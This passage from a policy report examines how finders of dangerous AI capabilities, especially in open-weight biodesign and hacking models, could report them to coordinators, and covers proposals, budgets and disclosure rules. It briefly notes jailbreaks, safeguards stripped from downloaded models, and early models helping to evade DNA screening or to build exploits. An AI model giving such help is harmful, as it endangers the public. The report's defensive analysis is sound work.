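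In that story, only one company has the model. The researchers wrote that early warning can prevent serious harm only if malicious people either do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get the model, and a single social media post can reveal the capability. The coordinator would therefore need to keep reports about such models strictly secret. Its working groups would also need members who can reduce the danger without changing the model, such as DNA companies, as the researchers recognized in a second scenario about a biological design tool.

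### What to put in a report

Kraprayoon and colleagues listed what a report should contain:

- the name and address of the developer;
- an identifier for the model;
- an indication of how sensitive the information is;
- all the tests of dangerous capabilities, with their results and the people involved;
- current and planned safeguards, including plans for responding to an incident;
- the computing power used in training, including the chips and their location.

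The reports would leave out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques. These details are commercially valuable, and a spy could use them to build a competing system. The coordinator could also withhold some information, such as the testers' names, when passing reports on to other agencies.

This form is for developers. A hobbyist could name the model and describe a few tests but would know little about the company's plans or chips. The exclusions protect trade secrets but include no instruction to leave out a working recipe for a pathogen. Marking a report as sensitive doesn't help much if someone has already received the recipe.

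The researchers wanted the coordinator to collect only what it needed to route each report, and they left the exact format to a later standard. In a version for outsiders, the report could state which copy of the model the finder used, what kind of help it gave, and why the finder thinks the help was competent. The finder would keep the transcript until an agency with a secure system asked for it.

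### The lost reporting duty and the choice of agency

The proposal grew out of Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report certain test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. Kraprayoon and colleagues recommended BIS as the coordinator largely because it already received these reports. BIS would have needed more money and a broader mandate, since it had limited means of sharing the reports with other agencies.

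They did not assume the duty would last. The order relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that the government had previously used only for limited surveys of defense companies, so a court might have rejected its use for permanent reporting. They also warned that the next administration might overturn the requirement. They wanted Congress to write it into law for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to let officials adjust the threshold as the technology changed.

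Congress had not done so when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the compulsory reports that the researchers had expected to make up most of the coordinator's early work, as well as the best reason for choosing BIS. Voluntary reporting remained legal, since it had never depended on the order, but outsiders had no more guidance on how to do it than before.

As a fallback, the researchers suggested information-sharing agreements like those the Department of Homeland Security signs with private organizations. The finder would promise accurate and complete information, and the agency would promise to keep it secure and use it only as agreed. This might suit METR or a university laboratory that expects to report regularly, but a hobbyist with a single finding is unlikely to negotiate a contract before reporting it.

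Kraprayoon and colleagues compared BIS with three other possible hosts. Some of their reasons have aged badly.

| Host | Reasons given in 2024 | Drawback or later change |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Already received reports; knows AI hardware; has contacts with computing providers | Lost its intake role with the order |
| AI Safety Institute, Commerce Department | Expertise in AI safety; belongs to a standards agency that does not regulate companies | Its successor, the government's AI testing center, is small and has no permanent leader |
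| CISA | Already shares cyber threat information with agencies and companies; its department also covers terrorism and CBRN threats | Its own expertise is mainly in cybersecurity |
| Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, Energy Department | Access to national laboratories, classified testing and nuclear weapons experts | Much smaller than the alternatives |

The Fable 5 case makes it harder to choose between the two Commerce Department offices, because the department took that model off the market using export controls, which BIS runs. A coordinator at BIS would work close to officials who can act, but a researcher who wants a fault fixed might hesitate to report to an office associated with shutting products down. The AI Safety Institute had no regulatory power, which would have reassured researchers, but its successor has since moved closer to the White House.

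### The budget and the queue

The researchers estimated that the coordinator would cost $8 million a year: $6 million for 15 employees at $400,000 each, $1.5 million for technology, $300,000 for meetings and outreach, and $200,000 for training. They adapted these figures from the budget of CISA's vulnerability management program. They expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, which works out to between $8,000 and $80,000 per report and between about seven and 67 reports per employee.

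These averages make the job look more expensive than it is, because most of the cost would be the same however many reports arrived. They also leave out much of the work, because the $8 million would pay only for receiving reports and sending them to the right agencies. Those agencies would need their own money to find out whether a model's advice was any good.

Most early reports would come from the five to ten companies developing the most advanced models. If ten companies each tested for four kinds of threat every quarter, they would produce 160 reports a year. The upper estimate of 1,000 therefore leaves room for several hundred from whistleblowers and outsiders. That estimate may now be too low, because AI can write a plausible report in seconds. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a similar problem in software, where AI finds vulnerabilities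 faster than organizations can fix them. At 10,000 reports a year, each of the 15 employees would have to handle about 667.

The researchers expected independent reporters to send more but less credible reports than other finders. Some could still be important because so many people might be looking. To sort reports quickly, the coordinator could give an electronic signature to AI companies, professional testers and known experts, and the system would automatically mark anything they signed as high priority. A well-known virologist might qualify, but a student's report of the same finding would be reviewed after every signed report, as would any anonymous report.

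Some ranking of this kind is hard to avoid, because an office that read everything in order of arrival could leave a serious warning from a professional tester waiting behind hundreds of complaints about rude chatbots. But a reporter's reputation is a poor substitute for evidence, as the Fable 5 dispute showed. Ranking by source works worst for open-weight models. Developers have little reason to keep testing other companies' published models, so the first warning may well come from someone the coordinator has never heard of.

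The researchers also proposed a common standard for judging reports, which could help with this. They modeled it on a system that Carnegie Mellon University developed for software and CISA now uses. That system assigns each vulnerability a course of action rather than a score, from "Track" for a minor problem to "Act" for an urgent one, based on factors such as technical impact and the possible effect on the public. The researchers warned that people would need to agree on what the categories mean, because one person might call a capability "high" risk if it could cause ten deaths and another only if it could cause 1,000. A coordinator could use the signatures to decide which reports to open first and this standard to decide which to pursue. It would also need to promise that someone would read every unsigned report within a few days.

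### How the other designs differ

The Federation of American Scientists published the early-warning memo one day after another proposal with a similar purpose. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) urged Congress to create an AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the AI Safety Institute. They estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

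The hub would cover more than its name suggests, accepting reports of hazards as well as incidents. The proposal specifically mentions dangerous capabilities such as help with CBRN weapons. Companies, researchers and members of the public could all report, using a form that allowed plenty of detail but required very little. They could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. A hobbyist with a downloaded model could clearly submit a report, which is not true of most later designs.

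Hersman (2026), a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. AI companies and intelligence agencies would use it to exchange classified information, beginning with biological threats. A company that noticed someone repeatedly asking about a pathogen could learn whether the pattern matched a known weapons program, and the government could learn how such people use AI. Only American citizens with security clearances would have regular access, and Hersman expected that group to stay small. She did not propose a way for independent researchers to report.

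Two plans, one from CNAS and one from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, concentrated on jailbreaks. After the Fable 5 dispute, CNAS proposed that the government's AI testing center work with the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave preferred an independent clearinghouse that would take reports from users and researchers year-round but verify their identities. Neither plan clearly covers a model that gives dangerous help without a jailbreak.

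**Legal protection.** The 2024 early-warning proposal would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, but most of its detailed protections are for companies. For example, the coordinator would exempt their trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and shield them from regulatory liability for what they report. Croxton and colleagues focused on employees. Hersman wanted a safe harbor for companies, with firewalls to keep regulators and the police from using shared information against them.

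The Department of Homeland Security came closer to what an outside researcher needs. In a report released in June 2024, its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office called for "safe harbor" reporting processes, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* explains that these processes were meant to encourage people to report vulnerabilities to the government without fear of prosecution. A company's safe harbor cannot protect researchers from prosecution. The department also recommended a standard framework for reporting hazards after a model's release, and common guidance for agencies on which information about AI and CBRN weapons to classify. These recommendations did not give anyone immunity.

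Hersman also noted that export controls can make it legally safer to say nothing than to share a sensitive finding. An official center could reduce this problem by specifying who may receive such findings and how to send them. This would help a graduate student at least as much as a large company with its own export lawyers, but only if the center accepted the student's report.

None of these plans sets a deadline for answering the finder. The 2024 proposal would set deadlines for developers to report, and it cites a law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have the clearinghouse notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then allow a limited embargo for repairs. This would prevent the delay of writing to one company, waiting, and then trying the next. CNAS proposed monthly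 meetings between the government and developers to track how well safeguards were holding up, as well as a standing process for individual reports.

CNAS gave the fullest account of the technical work that would follow a report. Officials would reproduce the jailbreak and variants of it, try them on other companies' models, judge the severity, inform other agencies and decide when the public could know. They would grade severity by how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, and whether it works only for a single answer or also for long tasks the model carries out by itself. They would also consider how dangerous the result is compared with what people could already get, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the method.

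Testing other models is particularly useful, because an outsider usually cannot afford it and a developer may have no access to its rivals' unreleased systems. But the four questions assume that safeguards stand between the user and the capability. If someone has removed the safeguards from a downloaded model and posted the result, any user can put any request to it. Only the question about how dangerous the results are would then distinguish a serious finding from a trivial one. The government would also have fewer ways to respond. Of the options CNAS listed, patches, identity checks and cutting off access would not affect existing copies. That would leave the broader option of strengthening the systems that attackers are likely to target.

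Barton-Cooper and Gleave paid more attention to the finder. After the embargo, their clearinghouse would help the finder publish, give them credit and pay them a bounty funded by the developers. It would also publish statistics on how often each model was jailbroken and how long fixes took. Croxton and colleagues suggested a riskier reward, in which people who contributed reports to their hub might get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's. That could work for reports about biased hiring software, but if the reports were about weapons, someone planning a poisoning would have a reason to submit one plausible report in order to read the rest.

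| Design | Host | Who may file | Legal cover | Speed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraprayoon and colleagues | BIS | Companies must; others may | Mainly for companies and whistleblowers | Deadlines for developers | Working groups verify and respond |
| Croxton and colleagues | NIST | Anyone | Confidentiality; whistleblower protection | No deadline | Staff follow up and inform agencies |
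| Homeland Security report | Not specified | Not specified | Safe harbor from prosecution | No deadline | Not specified |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Independent organization | Users and researchers, after identity checks | Limited nondisclosure agreements | Limited embargo | Grading, repair, publication, bounty |
| CNAS | Government testing center and NSA | Not specified | Not specified | Standing process | Reproduction, grading, matched response |
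| Hersman | New classified center | AI companies and agencies | Safe harbor and firewalls for companies | Continuous exchange | Comparison with intelligence; warnings |

### Inside or outside government

The best argument for a government host is that assessing some reports requires classified information. An independent coordinator whose staff lacked clearances could not find out whether a bomb design resembled a real one, or whether a terrorist group was already trying to obtain the pathogen in a transcript. Government agencies can also do more in response to a report. They can fund a vaccine, warn allies, tell utilities which systems to repair first, and take a product off the market within days, as happened to Anthropic. Kraprayoon and colleagues gave both reasons for preferring the government, while accepting that much of the expertise on AI models lies outside it.

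The same power may deter researchers. Some have broken a developer's terms of service, and others are foreign citizens who may not want to send an American agency a document about weapons. The administration also asked its testing center to stop publishing assessments of models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, so an outsider who reported to the center might never see a public result. Some researchers may also fear that an agency such as the NSA would secretly use a reported capability instead of defending against it. No survey appears to have measured how many people these worries would deter.

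Supporters of an independent host also expect it to be faster, because it would need no act of Congress and could hire people without waiting for clearances. A private group can move quickly when the defenders are companies. In the Paraphrase Project, the main DNA screening tools had their first patch within a week or two. Government can also move quickly. DARPA announced CERT the month after the Morris worm, and in 2026 the Trump administration launched a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within about six weeks of ordering it. Political interest probably affects speed more than the type of host does.

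A body that is independent of the government can still depend on developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have developers pay for the bounties, which is fair but gives the clearinghouse a reason to please its funders when it grades their failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, already has an agreement under which members share information about risks. It would be less suited to reports about models from companies that have never joined, which may include many developers of open-weight models.

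An independent body could still work closely with government. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as independent hosts. Both have experience running federally funded research centers, which can employ people with clearances while remaining outside the agencies. CERT/CC, which is part of the Carnegie Mellon institute, already takes researchers' reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinates closely with CISA.

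A similar division would suit reports of dangerous capabilities. An independent front desk would take the first, sanitized report, acknowledge it, protect the finder's name and check whether the claim was plausible. Each lead agency would keep a secure desk to receive the transcript and would have to tell the coordinator whether it had accepted the case. Congress would still need to settle the legal questions, because a university cannot promise that a finder won't be prosecuted. Nuclear designs would need an exception and should go straight to the Energy Department. The arrangement would cost more than a single office, and the front desk and the agencies might blame each other for delays. But hobbyists would have somewhere to report, and intelligence agencies would not have to handle messages from the public.

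### What Washington has taken up

By December 2026, the administration had built a clearinghouse for cybersecurity, but not for dangerous capabilities. President Trump ordered the Treasury and other agencies to create it in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. The White House (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities from across industries.

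Gold Eagle collects software weaknesses that AI systems have discovered, checks them, removes duplicates and helps get them patched. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle notifies software makers through VINCE, the Carnegie Mellon system to which FLARE-AI can also send reports. If a model found a weakness in a water utility's software, it would make sense to report it to Gold Eagle. But Gold Eagle has no obvious use for a report that the model can find such weaknesses in general, let alone for a report about a pathogen.

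The clearinghouse shows how hard it is to make people comfortable with reporting, even within software. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its vulnerabilities (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). Kraprayoon and colleagues had recommended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share certain cyber threat information, as the model for protecting reports about AI capabilities. But the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it, and Wiley's lawyers advised companies to look for other protection, such as contract terms, in case it lapsed.

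Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts thought the government had promised too much for Gold Eagle, though it might help organizations decide what to patch first. Its funding is also uncertain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order relied on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the next fiscal year. The report adds that collecting so much sensitive material in federal systems could attract attackers. A collection of reports about weapons would attract them even more.

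The same order set up a voluntary process for examining new models before release. The NSA runs the classified tests that determine which models the process covers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the choice of the NSA significant because it puts an intelligence agency in the lead. The tests measure cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might not qualify. Hersman argued in July that the administration's approach focused too much on cyber threats, and proposed using its planned partnerships with AI companies to set up her center. The government does not appear to have announced such a center since.

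Congress has shown more interest in requiring developers to report than in receiving reports from outside researchers. A House bill introduced on June 25, 2026, would require companies to report their frontier models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would restore some of the reporting that the government lost when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and would give it a firmer legal basis.

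*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three broader proposals under discussion by early December: the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to obtain approval before every release of an advanced model.

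Any of these regulators could house a coordinator, and their staff would know more about AI than a state emergency office does. But the power to block a model's release is of little use once its weights are public. For models with public weights, the regulator would need a way to hear from people who test them after release, and the authority to pass warnings to agencies and companies that can strengthen society's other defenses.

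## Scenarios: acting on a report about an open-weight model

The 2024 proposal for an early-warning office came with a scenario about an AI tool that designs viruses. In it, researchers discover the danger before the tool's release, while the developer can still hold it back. If someone finds the same ability in a model that people have already downloaded, the developer can no longer do that, and the report can help only by strengthening other defenses or influencing what developers release next.

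### A biodesign tool, before and after release

Most of the virus designs from earlier versions of the tool would not have worked, but the share of workable designs has grown with each version. The newest version could meaningfully speed up work on a biological weapon, and some of its designs might pass DNA companies' screening because they don't resemble any known pathogen. According to forecasts, many other groups could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months, and some might publish it.

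Academic biosecurity researchers discover this while testing the new version. They tell the developer, which may be legally required to inform the coordinator. If it isn't required to and says nothing, the researchers can go to the coordinator themselves. The coordinator sends the report to a working group led by the Defense Department or the Department of Health and Human Services. The group tests the finding in a military laboratory and brings in other agencies to judge what the tool could produce.

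In the longer term, agencies ask the developer to limit the tool to people with an institutional affiliation and a reasonable purpose. DNA companies and researchers develop screening that does not rely only on resemblance to known pathogens. The government may push for a signed certificate on each design, which DNA companies could check for signs of harmful intent. Health agencies explore whether the tool can also speed up vaccine design.

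Now suppose the developer published the weights a month before the researchers began testing.

| Step | Before release | After people have downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Developer can delay the release | Too late to delay; the report must reach other defenders |
| Triage | 6 to 12 months before similar tools spread | No head start, except over people who have not noticed the ability |
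| Validation | Laboratory tests while the tool stays private | Same tests, while anyone can use the tool |
| Access limits | Keep out most people without a good reason | Fail for existing copies |
| Signed certificates | Developer can build them in | Fail unless DNA companies refuse every design without one |
| Better DNA screening | Works if ready before release | Still works, but late |
| Vaccines and monitoring | Can begin early | Still work, but late |

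A published tool is easier to validate in one respect, because the government can download it without the developer's cooperation. But it remains available during laboratory tests, whereas a developer can delay the release of an unpublished tool until the results are in. The coordinator might therefore have to alert DNA companies based on computer predictions, which were enough for the Paraphrase Project to produce its screening patch.

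The second version of the scenario is probably more realistic for biology, where developers often publish their tools. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3 as open source in December 2025. RFdiffusion3 designs proteins, not whole viruses, and is about ten times faster than its predecessor.

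### Open-weight models in late 2026

The best general-purpose open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind. Its score on a general index matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual gap at about four months. These figures compare publicly available models, so developers may have reached the same level earlier in private.

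The gap is wider for hacking. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model performed about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Barry identifies that open-weight model as GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Government tests give a better idea of what such models can do. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, gave an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, a simulated company network to attack. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack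 once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself if someone gave it initial access and directed it to attack. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so a real network would usually be harder to attack.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on known software weaknesses. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI did not grade those answers for accuracy, so the result shows that GLM-5.2 will discuss dangerous biology, but not whether its advice would work. People who run the model themselves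 can also get around its safeguards.

The other public evidence on biology is indirect. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, reports that leading models outperform human experts on tasks relevant to biosecurity. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind, they may soon do the same. However, a high test score does not prove that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

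### Who can still act

A hosting platform can probably act fastest. Hugging Face, the largest, can take a model down, and it lets publishers "gate" a model by requiring people to request access. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a determined person can look for a copy elsewhere. A gate added after release affects only new downloads. A warning on the model's page might help companies that have built the model into their products, but misusers would also learn from it what they could do with the model.

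Two past removals show that copies of a model can remain available after it is taken down. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model its creator had trained on posts from an internet forum notorious for offensive content, but copies still circulated elsewhere. In 2024, the company Runway deleted its popular image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and other users soon offered copies on the same site. Neither removal concerned weapons, and no platform appears to have announced one that did. A platform that removed a model for that reason would need to find altered versions as well as exact copies, and Hugging Face already hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in 2025, according to *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG.

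Before reporting a model to a platform, a finder should also check who will see the report. Hugging Face has in the past told users that reporting a model through its page opens a public discussion. That is fine for reporting a broken download, but not for disclosing that a model can design pathogens.

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can influence how those models are used, even though anyone can download the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most individuals who want to use it will therefore go through a company, which can filter answers, check customers' identities, keep records or stop offering the model. Each company controls only its own service,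 so the coordinator would have to warn all of them. These measures also don't affect customers who rent powerful servers and install their own copy, and they matter much less for biodesign tools, many of which can run on a single machine.

The developer cannot fix the copies people already have, but it can change its next model. In October 2026, as fears of AI-powered attacks grew, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The change came three months after the British and American tests of Kimi K3, but no public evidence shows that the tests prompted it. It did not affect Kimi K3 itself, whose weights Moonshot had published in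 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so some of the earlier skill may remain.

It is unclear how well leaving dangerous data out of a model's training works. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it was ten times as effective as later safeguards at preventing people from retraining a model for harm, although it may also remove useful abilities. But in specialized biology models, Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that users could sometimes quickly restore the missing knowledge. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents may also help people remove such safeguards. A developer that receives a report should therefore test the most dangerous version of its next model that a hostile user could make. OpenAI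 did this for gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that versions the company had deliberately trained for biology and hacking performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level.

The developer can also withhold the next model's weights. CFG notes that OpenAI delayed its open-weight release over safety concerns, but that when a more cautious company keeps a model private, another may freely publish one that is just as capable.

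Developers can act on a report more easily when the model is closed. In October 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without its external filters. That version rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates its preliminary findings to October 30 and its receipt of updated versions to November 6. The updated model refused every such request, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. The external filters had blocked these requests all along, so the public was never exposed to this weakness. If OpenAI had already published the early version's weights, the same report would have led to a safer new model, but the old one would have stayed in circulation.

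DNA companies can improve their screening without the developer's help, but they need to know what kinds of design it misses, ideally with examples to test against. The report must therefore reach the people who write the screening software. A customer rejected by one company can still try another that does not screen. NTI reports that the first serious bipartisan legislation to make screening mandatory appeared in early 2026. Such a law would make reports about biodesign tools more valuable, because an improved screening method could protect more of the market.

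Health agencies can prepare for attacks that get past these defenses. Bengio and colleagues list early detection networks, contact tracing, and stockpiles of vaccines and medical equipment among the options, but add that there is little evidence of how well such measures work against AI-related threats. An agency could learn from a report which kind of pathogen to prepare for, but would need months to act on it. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, developed exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization.

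Security agencies have quicker options against hacking. They can urge water utilities to isolate their control systems, keep backups offline and repair the weaknesses a model is most likely to exploit. They can also look for people trying to use the capability. Export controls are less promising once the weights are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right choke points.

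### Whether reporting is worth the trouble

There is a serious case that reporting is of little use here. Every copy of the model will still work after the report, and the people most likely to misuse it are the least likely to accept an update. If news of the report leaks, they may learn of a capability they would never have looked for. Governments already test the most prominent open-weight models, so a hobbyist may only be telling them what they already know. If agencies cannot do anything about the capability, keeping a secret file on it adds to what spies could steal.

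The main reply is that a warning can give defenders time, and some defenses need very little. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute regards the gap between closed and open models as a window for preparation. Security teams with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find weaknesses before similar models become freely available. The gap is currently three to seven months, depending on the measure. That would have been long enough for the Paraphrase Project's first screening patch, which took a week or two, but not for a COVID-19 vaccine. A utility might isolate its most important computers in that time but still need years to replace old equipment.

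This argument is strongest for a report about a closed model, because such a report gives warning of what open-weight models may do next. If the model is already public, the lead time lasts only until misusers discover the capability, and nobody can say how long that will take. The finder can extend that time by reporting privately. The risk of alerting misusers comes mostly from publicity, so it is a reason to choose recipients carefully but a much weaker reason to tell nobody.

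Reports can also improve decisions about later releases. Bengio and colleagues explain that an open-weight model can be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the danger from models and other technology already available. Each release may look acceptable by that standard while the total risk keeps growing. Reports of what people could do with earlier models would help developers and governments notice this. According to Mozilla, policymakers in Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined it. Evidence that a particular model gives accurate, usable help would be much more relevant to such a debate than CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was willing to answer.

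On balance, a private report is worth making if the capability is unexpected and somebody can reduce the danger without changing the model. An unfamiliar biodesign tool that defeats DNA screening meets both conditions. A report that Kimi K3 is good at hacking would add little because two governments have already published its hacking scores.

### Publishing when no fix will come

CERT/CC's usual 45-day disclosure deadline makes little sense when nobody can patch the copies in circulation. But without any deadline, an agency could leave a report unread for years and claim it was being cautious.

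A coordinator could instead set a deadline for answering the finder and make publication depend on the progress of defenses. For example, it might have to tell the finder within 45 days which defenders had accepted the case and what they planned to do. It would then review the need for secrecy every three months, and an agency that wanted more time would have to explain how it would use that time. For the biodesign tool, the coordinator might publish a general account once the main screening programs could catch the new designs, but it could keep the designs themselves secret indefinitely.

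*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to make these decisions. The framework, developed for the research organization RAND's own biosecurity work, scores a finding on five-point scales for the probability and impact of misuse. The two scores place it in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Researchers can publish low-risk work normally but may have to leave methods or data out of high-risk work, and RAND may halt the most dangerous projects. An independent reviewer checks the judgment, and the assessment continues during and after the project. Continuing assessment suits open-weight models better than a fixed disclosure date because the risk changes as defenses improve and other models catch up. A researcher working alone would need a coordinator to provide the independent reviewer.

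Publication can be justified before the defenses are finished. If criminals are already using the capability, secrecy mainly keeps their potential victims uninformed. If thousands of utilities need to act, a confidential warning to all of them will probably leak, so it may be better to publish the defensive advice and leave out the model's attack plans. If every recipient ignores the report, the finder could reasonably publish the date of the report, the general kind of danger and the lack of a response, which would put pressure on the recipients without explaining how to cause the harm.

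Deciding whether to name the model is harder. The British and American institutes named Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights, and described its hacking ability without releasing any working attacks. Attackers probably learned little from the name, since they could already find the strongest models on public rankings. But the name of an obscure biodesign tool could be the most useful detail in the notice to someone planning an attack. Hosting platforms and DNA companies should get that name privately, and the public notice can leave it out until they have had time to act.

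## Anonymous reporting: evidence from other fields

A researcher who knows where to send a report may still be afraid to sign it. Only three of the 12 AI reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared accepted anonymous reports. Software security and aviation have decades of experience with people who want to report a danger without everyone involved learning their names. Much of that experience applies to AI, although aviation never had to handle reports that could help someone build a weapon.

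### Anonymous, pseudonymous and confidential

People often call a report anonymous when it is only confidential, and the two protect the sender against different things.

| Kind of report | What the recipient knows | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Nothing about who sent it | The recipient revealing the name, by choice, by accident or under a court order | The contents or the internet connection give the sender away |
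| Pseudonymous | An invented name, and that several messages came from the same person | Much the same | Someone links the invented name to the real one, for example through an email account |
| Confidential | The sender's real name | The developer, an employer or the public learning the name | The recipient leaks the name, hackers steal it, or a court demands it |

The right choice depends on whom the finder fears. A student who worries that a company will close their account needs only a coordinator that withholds their name from the company. A government office's promise of confidentiality protects a student much less if they fear prosecution, because the office may have to share what it knows with prosecutors.

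### A drop box that allows questions

Nobody can reply to an unsigned letter. If a letter reports that a model gives good advice about a toxin but leaves out which version of the model, the investigation may end there. Anonymous drop boxes solve this problem by giving each report its own key, which the sender can use to return and answer questions. Two free systems of this kind are SecureDrop, which many news organizations use, and GlobaLeaks, which is popular with public agencies and companies.

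1. The finder opens the drop box with Tor, a browser that relays the connection through several computers so that the website cannot see where it began.
2. The finder writes a message without creating an account or giving an email address.
3. The software generates a random case key. In SecureDrop this is a phrase of several words, and in GlobaLeaks a 16-digit number. The finder writes it down.
4. Staff read the message and leave a question in the case file, such as whether the finder had altered the model.
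5. The finder returns a few days later, enters the key, reads the question and answers it.

The staff never have the finder's address, so they cannot reveal it, but they also cannot contact a finder who loses the key or stops checking for messages. The European Union's AI Office already lets people answer questions anonymously through its whistleblower tool, and other offices could set up a similar tool at little cost.

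A drop box hides where a report was sent from, but the report itself can still identify the finder. A virologist who describes an unusual experiment in the same terms as a recent paper may be easy to identify, and a document's metadata can include its author's name. An employer may also notice that someone used Tor on the office network. Finders can reduce these risks by using their own computer and leaving out details that only a few people could know.

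### Anonymous reports of software flaws

The European Union requires its member states to let people report software vulnerabilities anonymously. Under Article 12 of the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law adopted in 2022, each member state must designate one of its computer security incident response teams as a coordinator to receive these reports. The team must follow up diligently and protect the reporter's anonymity. It also contacts the companies concerned, assists the reporter and negotiates when the vulnerability will be made public. Article 12 sets no deadline for the follow-up.

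*CVD Policy*, a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), shows that governments handle anonymous reporting differently. Germany offers an anonymous channel on its cybersecurity office's web portal. Croatia and Hungary take reports at a dedicated email address, so a sender's anonymity depends partly on how carefully they set up their account. Hungary's coordinator is also part of the country's Special Service for National Security, which may deter the people who most want to hide their names. The Dutch coordinator accepts pseudonyms in reports about central government systems and responds within three days.

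Luxembourg's response team, CIRCL, accepts anonymous reporters but requires them to open an account. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy*, CIRCL may share a reporter's identity with the affected organization where necessary, unless the reporter has clearly asked for anonymity.

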